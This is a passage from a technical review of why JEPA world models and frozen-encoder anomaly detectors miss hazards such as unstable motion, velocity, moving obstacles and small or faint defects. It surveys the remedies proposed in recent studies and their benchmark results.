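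Even so, the light removes less leakage than one might expect. With probability $(1+q)/2$, it correctly indicates which photograph will be replaced. This gives 0.19 bits of information when $q$ is 0.5 and a full bit only when $q$ is 1. The light can compete for space in the encoder only because the photographs are also hard to predict. The test had none of the fixed scenery that would occupy the encoder on a real street.

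Another experiment used two pairs of photographs, A with B and C with D. Within each pair, a photograph could reappear in the other's position in the next frame. As the chance of C reappearing in D's position rose from 60% to 100%, the latent states shifted from representing mainly A and B to mainly C and D. This happened in all three training runs, although nothing about A and B had changed. Whether an encoder keeps a hazard can therefore depend on an unrelated part of the scene. Levy and colleagues point out that adding sensors for an independent, highly predictable process could displace features of the original observations.

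A predictable set can also become too large for the encoder's capacity. The researchers enlarged a competing group from two photographs to 16 while keeping its average predictability the same, and its photographs became harder to recognise with each increase. At 16 photographs, the unchanged pair A and B was better represented than the group in all three runs. This reversal appeared in only one of three runs with weaker regularisation. The photographs' size and layout also had to change as the group grew, so capacity may not account for the whole effect.

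In the remaining experiments, the researchers tried to influence which features the encoder kept. In one, they added a loss for reconstructing a coarse version of C from the latent state. At the highest weight, D was almost as easy to recognise as C, although the model never had to reconstruct D, while A and B generally became harder to recognise. A loss that preserves information about one hazard could therefore cause the encoder to discard information about another. The researchers ran each setting only once.

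In the other steering experiment, the predictor received C directly through a separate encoder. D became easier to recognise when C was copied to it at least 75% of the time, but harder at 60%. A became easier to recognise and B mostly harder, which the theory does not explain because it assigns a value to them only as a pair. Levy and colleagues suggest that actions similarly make a JEPA favour the things an agent can affect. They have not tested this with real actions, and the action-conditioned models lost the dot and patch, which is evidence against relying on it.

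These experiments support the direction of most of the predicted effects, but they do not show how large those effects would be in a large model trained on natural video. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the best possible encoder and that every candidate encoder matches the regulariser's target distribution exactly. In practice the match is loose, as Das and Chaudhari found for LeJEPA. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying hazards that an encoder might discard than for showing that a particular encoder has kept one.

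### How masking changes the choice

In V-JEPA and similar models, the choice of which parts of the picture to mask determines what the encoder has to work out. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, studied this in 151 training runs. For images, they hid the same number of patches each time and changed only their arrangement. A linear classifier then had to recognise 100 kinds of object from the trained model's features:

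| Hidden patches | Objects recognised |
|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 40.8% |
| Strips one patch tall | 40.3% |
| Four blocks | 64.3% |
| Two blocks | 65.3% |

A masked strip can cover as much of the picture as a masked block, but every point in it is close to something visible, so the model can fill it quite well by continuing the nearby colours and edges. This doesn't work for the middle of a large block, which is too far from anything visible, so the encoder has to represent the content of the scene.

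When local interpolation is enough to predict the targets, the encoder can learn features that make interpolation work even better, because the targets come from a moving average of the encoder itself. Xie and Alanwar tested this explanation by using targets from a trained, frozen model instead. The gap between random and block masks fell from 19 percentage points to 1.5. Predicting pixels, which the encoder also cannot change, reduced the spread across eight kinds of mask from 25 points to 7.

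Features that were better for recognizing objects kept less fine detail. Masks that were harder to fill in generally produced features from which a linear readout recovered the original pixels less accurately. Choosing a mask for its recognition score might therefore produce an encoder that is worse at registering a faint gloss on the floor, although the study did not test any hazards.

For video, hiding whole frames gave the worst results of all the masks tested. With 90% of the video hidden, a classifier recognised 31% of actions, compared with 41% when the hidden patches were scattered at random. Neighbouring frames make a missing frame easy to fill in, much as neighbouring pixels do for a missing strip. This explanation failed on audio, however, and the image and video results come from one small type of network and one dataset each. LeWM's training is loosely similar to hiding whole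 frames, because it predicts one whole frame from the frames just before it, and copying the last frame is often a good first guess. But LeWM also receives actions and is not given the frames that follow.

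## What do trained models leave out, and what restores it?

Five studies from September to November 2026 looked for physical quantities missing from JEPA world models that had not collapsed. Each then changed the training and measured what this restored. They mostly used small simulations and judged the results by planning success or by reading quantities out of the latent states. None tested whether the change made latent prediction error a better warning signal.

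### The ball the model was supposed to move

In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWM on a simulated box containing two balls. The white ball moves by itself and bounces off the walls, while the red ball moves only in response to actions. The task is to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one, so a planner needs to know where both balls are.

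To find out what the encoder kept, the researchers encoded pairs of frames and compared the distance between the two latent states with the distance between each ball's two positions. If the encoder represents a ball's position, the two distances should tend to rise together. Their rank correlation was 0.4006 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red one. The latent states varied widely, so the encoder had not collapsed completely.

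Distances can miss information that an encoder stores in a less obvious form, so Zhu and colleagues also trained small networks to read the positions from the latent states. The estimates correlated with the true positions at more than 0.99 for the white ball but only 0.06 for the red one. The red ball was as predictable as the action-controlled dot in the videos of Sobal and colleagues, so unpredictability doesn't explain why its position was lost. If the red ball jumped across the box, this model's prediction error would probably hardly change.

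The remedy is an auxiliary head, a small extra network that learns to recover the objects' positions from the latent state during training. Its errors count towards the training loss, and this trains the encoder to keep the positions. The head also receives predicted latent states, which trains the predictor to preserve the positions too.

The targets come from bounding boxes, which give each object's centre, width and height. Identical balls cause a difficulty, because nothing in the image determines which is ball 1 and which is ball 2. Adding up their coordinates would remove the ordering, but balls at positions 1 and 3 would then have the same total as two balls at position 2. Zhu and colleagues instead pass each box $b_i$ through sine and cosine waves before adding:

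$$y = \sum_i \bigl[\cos(W^\top b_i),\ \sin(W^\top b_i)\bigr].$$

The columns of $W$ are fixed frequencies. At a frequency of 1, the cosines add up to −0.45 for balls at 1 and 3, but −0.83 for two balls at 2. With enough frequencies, different arrangements almost always have different totals, and the order in which the balls are listed doesn't affect those totals.

The head made a large difference to planning:

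| Balls moving by themselves | Steps planned ahead | LeWM | LeWM with the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.1% | 92.4% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.0% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 2.7% | 81.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 1.9% | 67.2% |
| 6 | 8 | 0.4% | 13.0% |

On Push-T and three other standard tasks, where LeWM already worked, the gains were between 2 and 5 percentage points.

The correlation between the white ball's position and latent distance fell slightly, from 0.42 to 0.33, even though the head had to recover that ball's position as well. With three white balls, their positions also became harder to read from the latent state. Levy and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in their picture collages, where protecting one photograph made others harder to recognise.

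An engineer can remove the head after training or keep it. In a separate experiment, a planner used the head to read ball positions from the model's forecasts and avoided plans with a predicted collision. With five white balls, the share of runs without a collision rose from 80% to 91%, though the red ball ended slightly further from its target.

The simulator supplied all these boxes. Adding random errors of about 1% of the image width to the box edges lowered success with three white balls from 81% to 76%, so the method tolerates some inaccuracy. Zhu and colleagues also built an automatic system that finds and tracks objects in video without labels, but they did not use it for their main experiments. Someone still has to decide which objects get boxes. In the standard tasks, only moving objects did, and that rule would exclude a wet patch on a corridor floor, which also lacks a clear edge.

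### Motion that grows unless something corrects it

A pole balanced on a cart has an unstable mode, a pattern of motion that grows by itself. A slight tilt becomes a larger one unless the cart moves to correct it. The proof by Toso and colleagues that a JEPA can discard every unstable mode at no cost in training loss is short. They split the state of a linear system into an unstable part $x^u$ and a stable part $x^s$:

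$$x^u_{t+1} = A_u x^u_t + \Delta x^s_t + B_u a_t, \qquad x^s_{t+1} = A_s x^s_t + B_s a_t.$$

The stable part evolves without any influence from the unstable part. If the encoder keeps only the stable part and rescales it to have the same spread in every direction, the next latent state follows exactly from the current one and the action, so the prediction loss is zero. If the stable part also has a Gaussian distribution, the latent states match SIGReg's target, and both loss terms are at their minimum. Latent surprise stays at zero even while the pole falls.

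This proof shows that the training loss allows such an encoder, but not that training favours it. An encoder that kept the unstable part could predict it just as well. Which encoder training produces may depend on the recordings, and recordings of a controller that avoids accidents rarely contain large deviations. Toso and colleagues imitated this in a system with one stable and one unstable direction, where the starting states varied 30 times as much along the stable direction. A JEPA with a single latent coordinate learned a direction far from the unstable one, and a controller that relied on it failed.

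Their remedy, endpoint inverse dynamics, adds a network that receives the first and last latent states of a short window and has to reconstruct the actions in between. In the linear case, the state after $H$ steps is

$$x_{t+H} = A^H x_t + C_H\,\mathbf{a}, \qquad C_H = \bigl[A^{H-1}B,\ \ldots,\ AB,\ B\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ lists the actions. From a given starting state, the actions affect the final state only through $C_H\mathbf{a}$. Now suppose the encoder discards a direction that the actions can produce. Some change to the actions would then move the final state along that direction without altering the final latent state, and the network could not tell the two lists of actions apart. If it recovers every list exactly, the encoder must therefore have kept every direction that actions can reach within $H$ steps.

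A longer window makes unstable modes stand out. After ten steps, the effect of a small push is about nine times as large in a mode that grows by a factor of 1.25 per step, but only about a fifth as large in one that shrinks to 0.85 times its size per step.

The guarantee requires recordings in which the actions taken from any given state vary freely, so recordings of a controller that always acts the same way in the same state don't qualify. The window also can't contain more action values than there are latent coordinates or state variables. In their experiments, Toso and colleagues used the loss to make the encoder more likely to keep these directions, but they didn't expect exact recovery.

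They tested it on balancing a pole on a cart, walking with a simulated two-legged robot and steering a point through a maze. The maze has no unstable modes. The table compares the best model trained with SIGReg alone, a model trained with endpoint inverse dynamics, and a controller that used the simulator itself:

| Task | SIGReg alone | Endpoint inverse dynamics | True simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
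| Cart and pole, linear controller | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Cart and pole, search over action sequences | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Walker, average distance | 0.66 m | 9.15 m | 14.43 m |
| Maze, linear controller | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Maze, search over action sequences | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials. The linear controller for the cart relies on a linear approximation of the model near the upright position, and that approximation was poor with SIGReg alone. But a planner that searched over action sequences balanced the pole every time with the same kind of model. The encoder had therefore kept information about the pole's motion, and the trained model's failure was milder than the one in the proof.

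The encoders received images and direct measurements, including the pole's exact angle and speed. In a related test with a frozen image encoder, every controller's success rate fell to zero without these measurements. The results therefore provide little evidence about robots that have only a camera.

### Speed that a still frame cannot show

An encoder that receives one frame without motion blur cannot capture how fast things are moving unless their positions already determine their velocity. *Frozen in a Frame* proves that this holds whatever the encoder's size or training. The limit also affects planning towards a goal image, because a plan that reaches the goal at full speed matches the image as well as one that stops there.

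The study tested whether velocity can be recovered from LeWM's three past latent states, using the released models for four tasks. Linear readouts recovered 94% to 98% of the variation in position but no velocity, even from three consecutive latent states. In Push-T, the researchers also started the simulator from pairs of states with the same positions and opposite velocities. The model's forecasts for the two states moved apart by less than 1% of the true separation. However, the researchers turned off damping only for this test. In the Push-T training data, objects stop almost as soon as nothing pushes them, so training gave the model little opportunity to learn how objects coast.

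The proposed fix, TI-JEPA, splits the latent state into a pose code, computed from one frame, and a motion code, computed from the differences between the pose codes of three consecutive frames. The network that computes the motion code has no constant term, so a still scene gives a motion code of exactly zero. The predictor has to forecast both codes, and training needs no velocity labels.

In three simulations where velocity does matter, a planner had to reach a goal and stop there. With TI-JEPA it finished 23% closer for a freely moving ball, 55% closer for a pendulum and 64% closer for a cart and pole. The comparison model's predictor saw only one frame, though, which is less than LeWM's predictor sees. The test with opposite velocities also included a three-frame predictor. A score of 1 means that the forecasts separated as far as the true motions did:

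| Simulation | One frame | Three frames | Motion code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Cart and pole | 0 | 0.21 | 1.15 |

Three frames were enough for the ball and the pendulum, so the explicit motion code clearly helped only with the cart and pole. TI-JEPA did not improve planning on Push-T. A motion code also can't contain the speed of an object that is missing from the pose code.

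### Moving obstacles in simple games

Karmann and colleagues found such missing objects in three simple games. In their version of Pong, the agent controls both bats. In Dino, a running dinosaur has to jump over cacti and loses a life when it hits one. In Golf, touching a moving obstacle stops the game. The researchers trained powerful readout networks to recover each item from the latent states. An error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average, and an error near 0 means almost perfect recovery:

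| Model | Pong: ball | Pong: bats | Pong: score | Dino: cactus | Golf: sliding bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 | 0.833 | 0.857 |
| LeWM, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 | 0.769 | 1.002 |
| LeWM, tuned for each game | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.990 | 1.001 |
| One-step inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 | 0.434 | 1.000 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.095 |

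In Pong, LeWM with default settings kept the slowly changing score but lost the ball. The ball was easier to recover from an untrained network, so training had removed information that random weights preserved. In Dino, the readout error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 and then climbed back to 1 as training continued, but the training loss did not reflect this. A much larger SIGReg weight restored most of the information about the ball in Pong, but tuning didn't restore the cactus or the bars, which the player has to avoid.

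MotionJEPA adds a second encoder, which receives a difference image made by subtracting one of two consecutive frames from the other. A small network must predict the encoding of this image from the two frames' ordinary latent states, which it can do only if those states contain information about what changed. Applying SIGReg to both kinds of encoding prevents collapse and leaves room to encode things that stay still. The method needs neither action labels nor a list of important objects, and the same settings worked in all three games.

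The researchers also added a wood-grain background to Push-T and three other tasks. The background stayed fixed during each run but differed between runs. Average planning success over 25 steps was 20% for LeWM, 77% with inverse dynamics, 82% with MotionJEPA and 86% with both.

Difference images don't show a floor that is wet throughout a recording unless the camera moves. When the robot drives, almost every pixel changes, and a small moving hazard would be harder to pick out from the shifting walls. The encoder for the difference images may also discard faint changes, because its training doesn't require it to reconstruct them.

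### An object that moves only on contact

*The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* uses a simulated linear system in which actions drive an arm and an object moves only when the arm touches it, just as a box in the corridor stays put until the robot bumps into it. The latent state is too small to hold both the arm and the object. The researchers trained some encoders with SVReg, which penalizes latent states that vary too little along randomly chosen directions. In about half of the training runs, which differed only in their random seed, these encoders kept the arm but dropped the object. Encoders trained with a stop-gradient, which treats the prediction target as fixed during each update, kept the object but represented the arm less smoothly.

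The study explains this with two features competing for one latent coordinate. Let $\varphi$ be a feature's persistence, the correlation between its present and next values. Let $\delta$ be the share of its variance that neither its present value nor the action predicts. If feature $i$ already occupies the coordinate, a trace of feature $j$ grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to

$$\delta_i - \delta_j - (\varphi_i - \varphi_j)^2 \quad \text{without a stop-gradient}, \qquad \varphi_i(\varphi_j - \varphi_i) \quad \text{with one}.$$

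A positive rate means that feature $j$ enters the latent representation. In an illustrative example, the arm has a persistence of 0.6 and an unpredicted share of only 0.04, because the action explains most of its movement. The object mostly rests, so its persistence is 0.95, and its unpredicted share is 0.0975.

| Already in the coordinate | Trying to enter | Without stop-gradient | With stop-gradient |
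|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Object | −0.18 | +0.21 |
| Object | Arm | −0.07 | −0.33 |

Without a stop-gradient, both rates are negative, so whichever feature is encoded first can stay, which could make the outcome depend on the random starting weights. With a stop-gradient, the object displaces the arm and then stays encoded. The proof assumes the two features are independent, but a real object moves because the arm pushes it, so the proof only approximates the experiment.

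Results also depended on chance in a simulation of a robot arm moving a cube. With SVReg, the encoder lost the cube's height in exactly those runs where it had registered the height least before training. The encoder kept the height if training used a stop-gradient for the first 20,000 steps and then switched to SVReg.

On Push-T, models trained with SVReg, VICReg or a version of SIGReg all lost the position of the resting block, but Maes and colleagues could read it from LeWM almost perfectly. The two studies used different encoders and training schedules, which may explain the conflicting results. An engineer can't assume that a model keeps an object's position just because a similar model did.

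The remedy, Slow SVReg, reserves a few latent coordinates for features that change slowly. Its predictor copies the current latent state and learns only the change, so an object at rest is almost trivial to predict. Planning success rose from 77% to 89% with the cube and from 75% to 87% on Push-T, and the encoder retained information about the block in most runs.

### What each remedy needs in advance

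The remedies differ in how much a designer has to know about a hazard before training:

| Remedy | What the designer supplies | What it favours | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary head | A list of objects and their boxes | The listed objects | Anything without a box |
| Endpoint inverse dynamics | Recorded actions that vary enough | Whatever the actions can change within the window | Things the agent cannot influence |
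| Motion code | Several consecutive frames | The speed of things in the pose code | Objects the pose code drops |
| Difference images | Consecutive frames | Visible changes | Still or faint hazards |
| Slow coordinates | How many to reserve and how strongly to favour slowness | Things that persist | Hazards that appear or change suddenly |

The auxiliary head requires the most knowledge and gives the most direct protection, but only for hazards on the list. The other remedies need no list and rely on a general assumption about what matters. For example, slow coordinates suit a floor that stays wet but would do little for a warning lamp that has just turned red.

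Action-based losses rest on the assumption that the important things are those the agent can affect. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) takes this furthest. It relies on recovering each action from two consecutive latent states to prevent collapse, with no penalty on the overall distribution of latent states. The table of games lists this method as one-step inverse dynamics, which kept the bats in Pong but lost the ball.

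A longer window could help with the ball, because a hit from a bat changes the ball's direction a few frames later. It could not help with the bars in Golf, which the player has to avoid but cannot move. Similarly, a corridor robot can get out of the way of an approaching forklift but cannot stop it. The robot can reconstruct its own wheel commands just from how its view of the walls has shifted. The theorem by Toso and colleagues doesn't cover the forklift, because the robot's actions cannot affect the forklift's position.

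The encoder is no more likely to keep the red lamp outside the X-ray room, because a robot's lack of movement is enough to reveal the command to stop. A wet floor is a partial exception, but only if the recordings include robots slipping. When the wheels slip, the same command moves the robot less far, so knowing that the floor is wet helps to reconstruct the command.

*CF-JEPA* (2026) uses inverse dynamics differently, to divide the latent state into a part for what the agent controls and a part for what it doesn't. The paper reports that this makes the model more robust than the standard inverse-dynamics loss does. The second part can represent the forklift, but training the model to recover actions doesn't favor encoding the forklift there rather than a flickering screen.

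## Why are small, rare and faint anomalies missed?

The wet stretch of corridor may fill only a few dozen pixels when it first comes into the robot's view. The usual tests of latent surprise involve much larger objects, so factory inspection provides better evidence about small anomalies. Inspection systems need to find scratches, pores and stains that look different each time, and many use a frozen encoder pretrained on general photographs. These systems can lose a small anomaly at several points, and retraining the encoder would fix only some of them.

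### Comparing patches with normal ones

A patch-feature detector starts from images without defects. An encoder such as DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, divides each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turns every square into a vector that also reflects its surroundings. The detector stores these vectors in a memory $M$. It then encodes each new image in the same way and scores every patch $p$ by the distance from its vector $f_p$ to the nearest stored one:

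$$s_p = \min_{m \in M} \|f_p - m\|.$$

PatchCore (2022) compares each patch's features with the nearest stored features from normal images, using an older convolutional encoder. PaDiM (2021) instead fits a Gaussian distribution to the normal features at each position, which suits products that always appear in the same place. AnomalyDINO later applied nearest-neighbour matching to DINOv2. Dinomaly2 (Guo, Lu and colleagues, *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All*, 2025) trains a decoder on normal images instead of storing patches. The decoder rebuilds the frozen encoder's features from a deliberately noisy summary, and the method scores each patch by how much the rebuilt features differ from the originals.

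None of these scores involves time. A stain that has been in view for several frames causes little latent surprise, because the predictor has already received it, but a patch detector can flag it in every frame. If a trolley vanishes between two frames, the empty corridor matches the stored normal patches, so only a forecast from earlier frames could reveal the change. Both methods depend on the encoder's output, so neither can detect a difference that the encoder drops.

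### Near-perfect scores on older benchmarks

Frozen features keep enough detail to detect many kinds of defect very accurately. On MVTec-AD, a standard benchmark of 15 kinds of product and surface, Dinomaly2 has an AUC of 99.9%, meaning that a random defective image almost always scores higher than a random normal one. On VisA, which has more complex products, its AUC is 99.3%. *Flownomaly* (Perrone Ribeiro, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) reached 97.8% and 95.3% on the same two benchmarks with only one normal image of each product.

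Detectors make more errors on harder benchmarks. Dinomaly2 scores 92.1% on Real-IAD, where many defects are tiny. MVTec AD 2, a newer benchmark with faint defects and changing light, is harder still. In *Towards High-Resolution Industrial Image Anomaly Detection*, Zhang, Xu and Zhou (2025) measured an AUC of 69.5% on MVTec AD 2 for the original Dinomaly at 512 by 512 pixels.

### Detail that never reaches the encoder

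Most detectors shrink the image before encoding it. According to *SubspaceAD* (2026), images in VisA measure about 1,500 by 1,000 pixels, while Dinomaly2's default input is 392 by 392. A scratch 8 pixels wide can shrink to a width of about 2 pixels. *Unsupervised Defect Detection for Surgical Instruments* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, a blood stain covering 10 pixels in a photograph of 3,024 by 4,032. At Dinomaly2's default size, the stain would cover about an eighth of one pixel, so even a perfect encoder would receive almost no trace of it.

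The usual remedy is tiling, which cuts the full-size picture into pieces and runs the detector on each. Zhang and colleagues built a system called HiAD that does this and also examines a shrunken copy of the whole picture, keeping the higher score at each point. They tested it on the three Real-IAD products with the smallest defects:

| Resolution | Method | PatchCore, AUC | Dinomaly, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
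| 256 × 256 | Whole picture, shrunk | 84.6% | 85.6% |
| 512 × 512 | Whole picture, shrunk | 91.4% | 89.0% |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | HiAD | 95.5% | 92.0% |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | HiAD | 98.4% | 94.3% |

Most of PatchCore's gain came from the tiles. It reached 97.3% at the highest resolution without the shrunken copy or HiAD's other main addition, which blends in features from lower resolutions. The choice of products favours high resolution, though. More defects went undetected on MVTec AD 2, where HiAD raised Dinomaly from 69.5% to 80.1% and PatchCore from 70.8% to 76.7%.

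Some of that benchmark's defects are faint as well as small. *SuperADD* (2026), an entry in a competition based on the benchmark, had an F1 score of 93.7% for marking defects on fabric but 0.00% on cans, where people can barely see the defects. F1 combines the share of defective pixels found with the share of marked pixels that are defective, so the detector correctly marked almost none of the defective pixels on cans.

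Tiling has drawbacks too. At full resolution, the grain of a metal surface can differ from anything in the training images, and Zhang and colleagues show that plain tiling can flag such grain as a defect. A large break can spread over several tiles, with too little of it in each to be recognisable. Tiling also takes more computing time. On one graphics processor, HiAD with PatchCore took 2.5 seconds to process a picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, and the fastest detector they tried took 0.8 seconds. That may be acceptable on a production line, but a moving robot would travel some distance before the result arrived.

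Even when the image isn't shrunk, the patch grid limits what a detector can resolve. A mark of 3 by 3 pixels covers less than 5% of a 14-by-14 patch, and the encoder describes the whole patch with one vector. *DINOv3 Visual Representations for Blueberry Perception Toward Robotic Harvesting* (2026) reports a related limit. Larger versions of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, outlined the fruit better, but the patch grid limited the detection of individual berries at every encoder size.

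### One bad patch among 1,764

A detector can register a defect in one patch and still miss it when it combines the patch scores. DINOv3 divides an image of 672 by 672 pixels into 42 by 42 patches, or 1,764 in all. Suppose every patch normally has an error of 1, and a defect raises one of them to 50. The average becomes

$$\frac{1763 + 50}{1764} \approx 1.028,$$

a rise of about 2.8%. Ordinary differences between scenes can easily be larger, and they hid the similar rise in surprise that Garrido and colleagues measured for impossible videos.

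Other ways of combining the scores preserve more of the signal:

| Image score | One patch at 50 times the usual error | One patch at twice the usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all patches | 1.03 | 1.0006 |
| Average of the top 1% (18 patches) | 3.7 | 1.06 |
| Average of the top 0.1% (2 patches) | 25.5 | 1.5 |
| Maximum | 50 | 2 |

Guo and colleagues normally average the top 1% of the anomaly map, but use the top 0.1% for Real-IAD because its defects are tiny. They could choose that fraction because they knew roughly how large the defects would be. An operator using LeWM can't make this adjustment because LeWM's encoder reduces the whole frame to a single vector, so there are no separate patch errors from which to pick the largest.

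The maximum patch error is more sensitive to small defects because it depends only on the worst patch, but any patch can cause a false alarm. Suppose normal errors follow a bell curve and vary independently between patches. A detector with one patch can keep false alarms to 1% of images with a threshold 2.3 standard deviations above the average. With 1,764 patches, the threshold for the maximum has to rise to about 4.4 standard deviations, so a defect that raises its patch's error by 3 standard deviations will usually go undetected. At ten frames a second, a 1% false alarm rate still means one false alarm every ten seconds on average.

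Averaging the patch errors works better than taking their maximum when a faint change covers the whole picture, such as a thin film of water across the floor. If the film raises every patch's error by a tenth of a standard deviation, the maximum hardly changes, but the average of 1,764 independent patches rises by 4.2 of its own standard deviations because it varies much less than a single patch does. The advantage is smaller in practice because real patches are not independent; a change of lighting, for example, affects many at once. An operator who doesn't know the size of the hazard might want both scores, but using both means more false alarms or higher thresholds.

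A detector can have a high AUC and still miss small defects at a usable threshold. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested detectors on real production defects. On one type of image, a detector that used DINOv2 features and the highest-scoring 1% of patches had an AUC of 97.4%. Deng set its threshold from 150 normal images, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, and measured 6.8% on new normal images. At that threshold, the detector caught 70.7% of point defects. PatchCore, which used only the highest-scoring patch, caught 26.3%, though it also had a different encoder.

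The DINOv2 result was unstable, ranging from 45.5% to 87.9% over three random divisions of the normal images, and only 33 point defects were available. A stricter target requires more data. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution, an engineer needs at least 299 independent normal images. If the threshold is the highest score among $n$ such images, the false-alarm rate exceeds 1% only when all $n$ scores fall below the top 1% of normal scores. The probability of this is $0.99^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 299$.

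Deng also checked whether the alarms were located at the defects. For the DINOv2 detector, the highest-scoring patches overlapped the defect 68.7% of the time. When Deng swapped in defect outlines from other images, the overlap was still 68.0%. Almost all of the apparent accuracy therefore came from the tendency of defects and high scores to occur in the same part of the picture.

### Features that hardly change

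A defect can also fill a whole patch and barely change the patch's vector. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *AD-DINOv3* that DINOv3's features mainly reflect what an object is, so a scratched part of a metal nut has features similar to those of an undamaged part. They illustrate this with a map of how similar the rest of an image is to one normal patch, in which the area of high similarity extends over the defect.

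One remedy is to train small additional networks on labelled defects from other products. Across four industrial datasets, this gave an average F1 score of 44.6% for marking defective pixels, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier method tested. The detector had no training images of the tested products, which makes the task harder, but it still made many errors.

One source of this insensitivity is augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each image. DINOv2 is trained to produce similar features for differently cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of a photograph. This helps the encoder recognise a dog in different lighting, but it can also make it less sensitive to a faint stain, which changes the colour only slightly.

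The detector's own augmentation can have a similar effect. Perrone Ribeiro and colleagues add 30 rotated copies of each normal image, which trains their detector to treat rotated parts as normal. Without the rotations, its AUC on MVTec-AD fell from 97.8% to 93.8%. But they switched the rotations off for transistors, which they could do because they knew in advance that a transistor's orientation matters.

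The choice of layer also matters. A vision transformer processes image patches through a series of layers, and Perrone Ribeiro and colleagues average features from the middle and later ones. Using a single late layer instead hardly changed the result on MVTec-AD but lowered the AUC on VisA from 95.3% to 92.0%. Using only early layers lowered the VisA AUC to 86.0%, so using features closer to the raw pixels does not help by itself.

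### Objects the encoder rarely met in training

Rare subjects contribute little to an average training loss, so an encoder trained on general photographs has little reason to separate clean surgical steel from steel with a hairline crack. Huang and colleagues tested Dinomaly on photographs of surgical instruments, adding one improvement at a time. The table gives the AUC for single pixels instead of whole images:

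| Defect | Released model | Fine-tuned, background removed | Tiling added | Encoder adapted too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 0.802 | 0.930 | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| Pores | 0.480 | 0.883 | 0.920 | 0.927 |
| Cuts | 0.523 | 0.862 | 0.899 | 0.902 |
| Corrosion | 0.429 | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.942 |
| Cracks | 0.549 | 0.883 | 0.899 | 0.933 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so the released model was useless for detecting anything except blood. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on clean instruments and removing the background, whose texture causes false alarms. Adapting the encoder's attention layers to surgical instruments added at most 0.007 for four defects and 0.034 for cracks. The encoder's unfamiliarity with surgical instruments therefore seems to have mattered less than the rest of the system's, except perhaps for cracks.

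Because real contaminated instruments are biohazards, the study used food colouring for 15 of its 300 defective samples and an image generator for the other 285. Generated defects may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so the study has limited bearing on hospital practice.

A newer and larger encoder does not necessarily detect anomalies better. Perrone Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the largest DINOv2, which has 1.1 billion parameters, with the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3. The AUC fell from 97.8% to 96.1% on MVTec-AD and from 95.3% to 94.8% on VisA. DINOv3 uses slightly larger patches, so they also enlarged its input to give both encoders the same 48-by-48 grid, but this hardly changed the results. The differences between the two encoders are close to the variation between runs. Within the DINOv2 family, going from the smallest encoder to the largest raised the AUC by 3.1 points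 on MVTec-AD and 3.5 on VisA.

### Normal parts in the wrong arrangement

Perrone Ribeiro and colleagues also show two failures unrelated to the anomaly's size. In one image, two wires in a cable had swapped places. Each piece of wire looked normal, so the anomaly map stayed essentially empty. In the other, a circuit board was missing a component. The map was blank again because the gap exposed ordinary board, which matched patches in the normal images.

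These two examples were chosen, so they don't show how often the detector fails. It had an AUC of 94.3% on cables and 93.1% on that type of circuit board, so it catches most defects in both categories. But an electrician would consider the missed defects serious, and higher resolution wouldn't reveal them. Smaller tiles could even make them harder to detect, because each tile contains less of the arrangement.

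Guo and colleagues address the related problem of objects that are normal in one place and abnormal in another, such as a car, which belongs on a motorway but not on a footpath. Their model, Dinomaly2, subtracts a vector that summarises the whole image from every patch vector, so that a car's features differ between the two scenes. Adding only this step to a basic version of the model raised the AUC on VisA from 96.2% to 97.4%. The subtraction probably does little for swapped wires, since the summary of the whole cable would be almost the same either way.

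Prediction over time could help if the arrangement changes while the camera is recording. But if someone miswired a cabinet before the corridor robot arrived, the robot's first frame would already contain the fault, and its forecasts would repeat it.

### Small obstacles on the road

In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) worked with the same kind of detector in a less controlled setting, road scenes. The detector, PixOOD, encodes street images with a frozen DINOv2 or DINOv3 encoder and compares each patch with 1,000 stored prototypes for each of 19 familiar classes, such as road or car. It gives a patch a high anomaly score if no class fits well.

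One test used LostAndFound, a set of 1,203 frames with small objects lying on the road. With DINOv2, average precision was 87.5%, and a threshold that caught 95% of obstacle pixels wrongly flagged 1.8% of normal ones. With DINOv3, average precision was 78.9%, and 14.6% of normal pixels were wrongly flagged at the same 95% detection rate. DINOv3's larger patches may explain part of the gap, although matching the patch grids made no difference in the factory tests.

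Other systems do even better on similar images. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision of 93.1% on the Lost & Found part of the Fishyscapes benchmark, compared with 70.6% for the method it builds on. When set to detect 95% of anomalous pixels, it wrongly flagged only 0.06% of normal pixels. Current detectors can therefore detect small obstacles on a road.

These results depend on which part of the image is scored. The standard tests count only pixels on the road and pavement, not buildings, trees or sky. When de Martino and colleagues scored PixOOD on the full frame, its average precision with DINOv2 fell from 87.5% to 0.2%, and catching 95% of obstacle pixels meant flagging 70% of all normal pixels. A vehicle could avoid many of these false alarms by first identifying which pixels show the road, but any mistake in that step could also exclude the obstacle.

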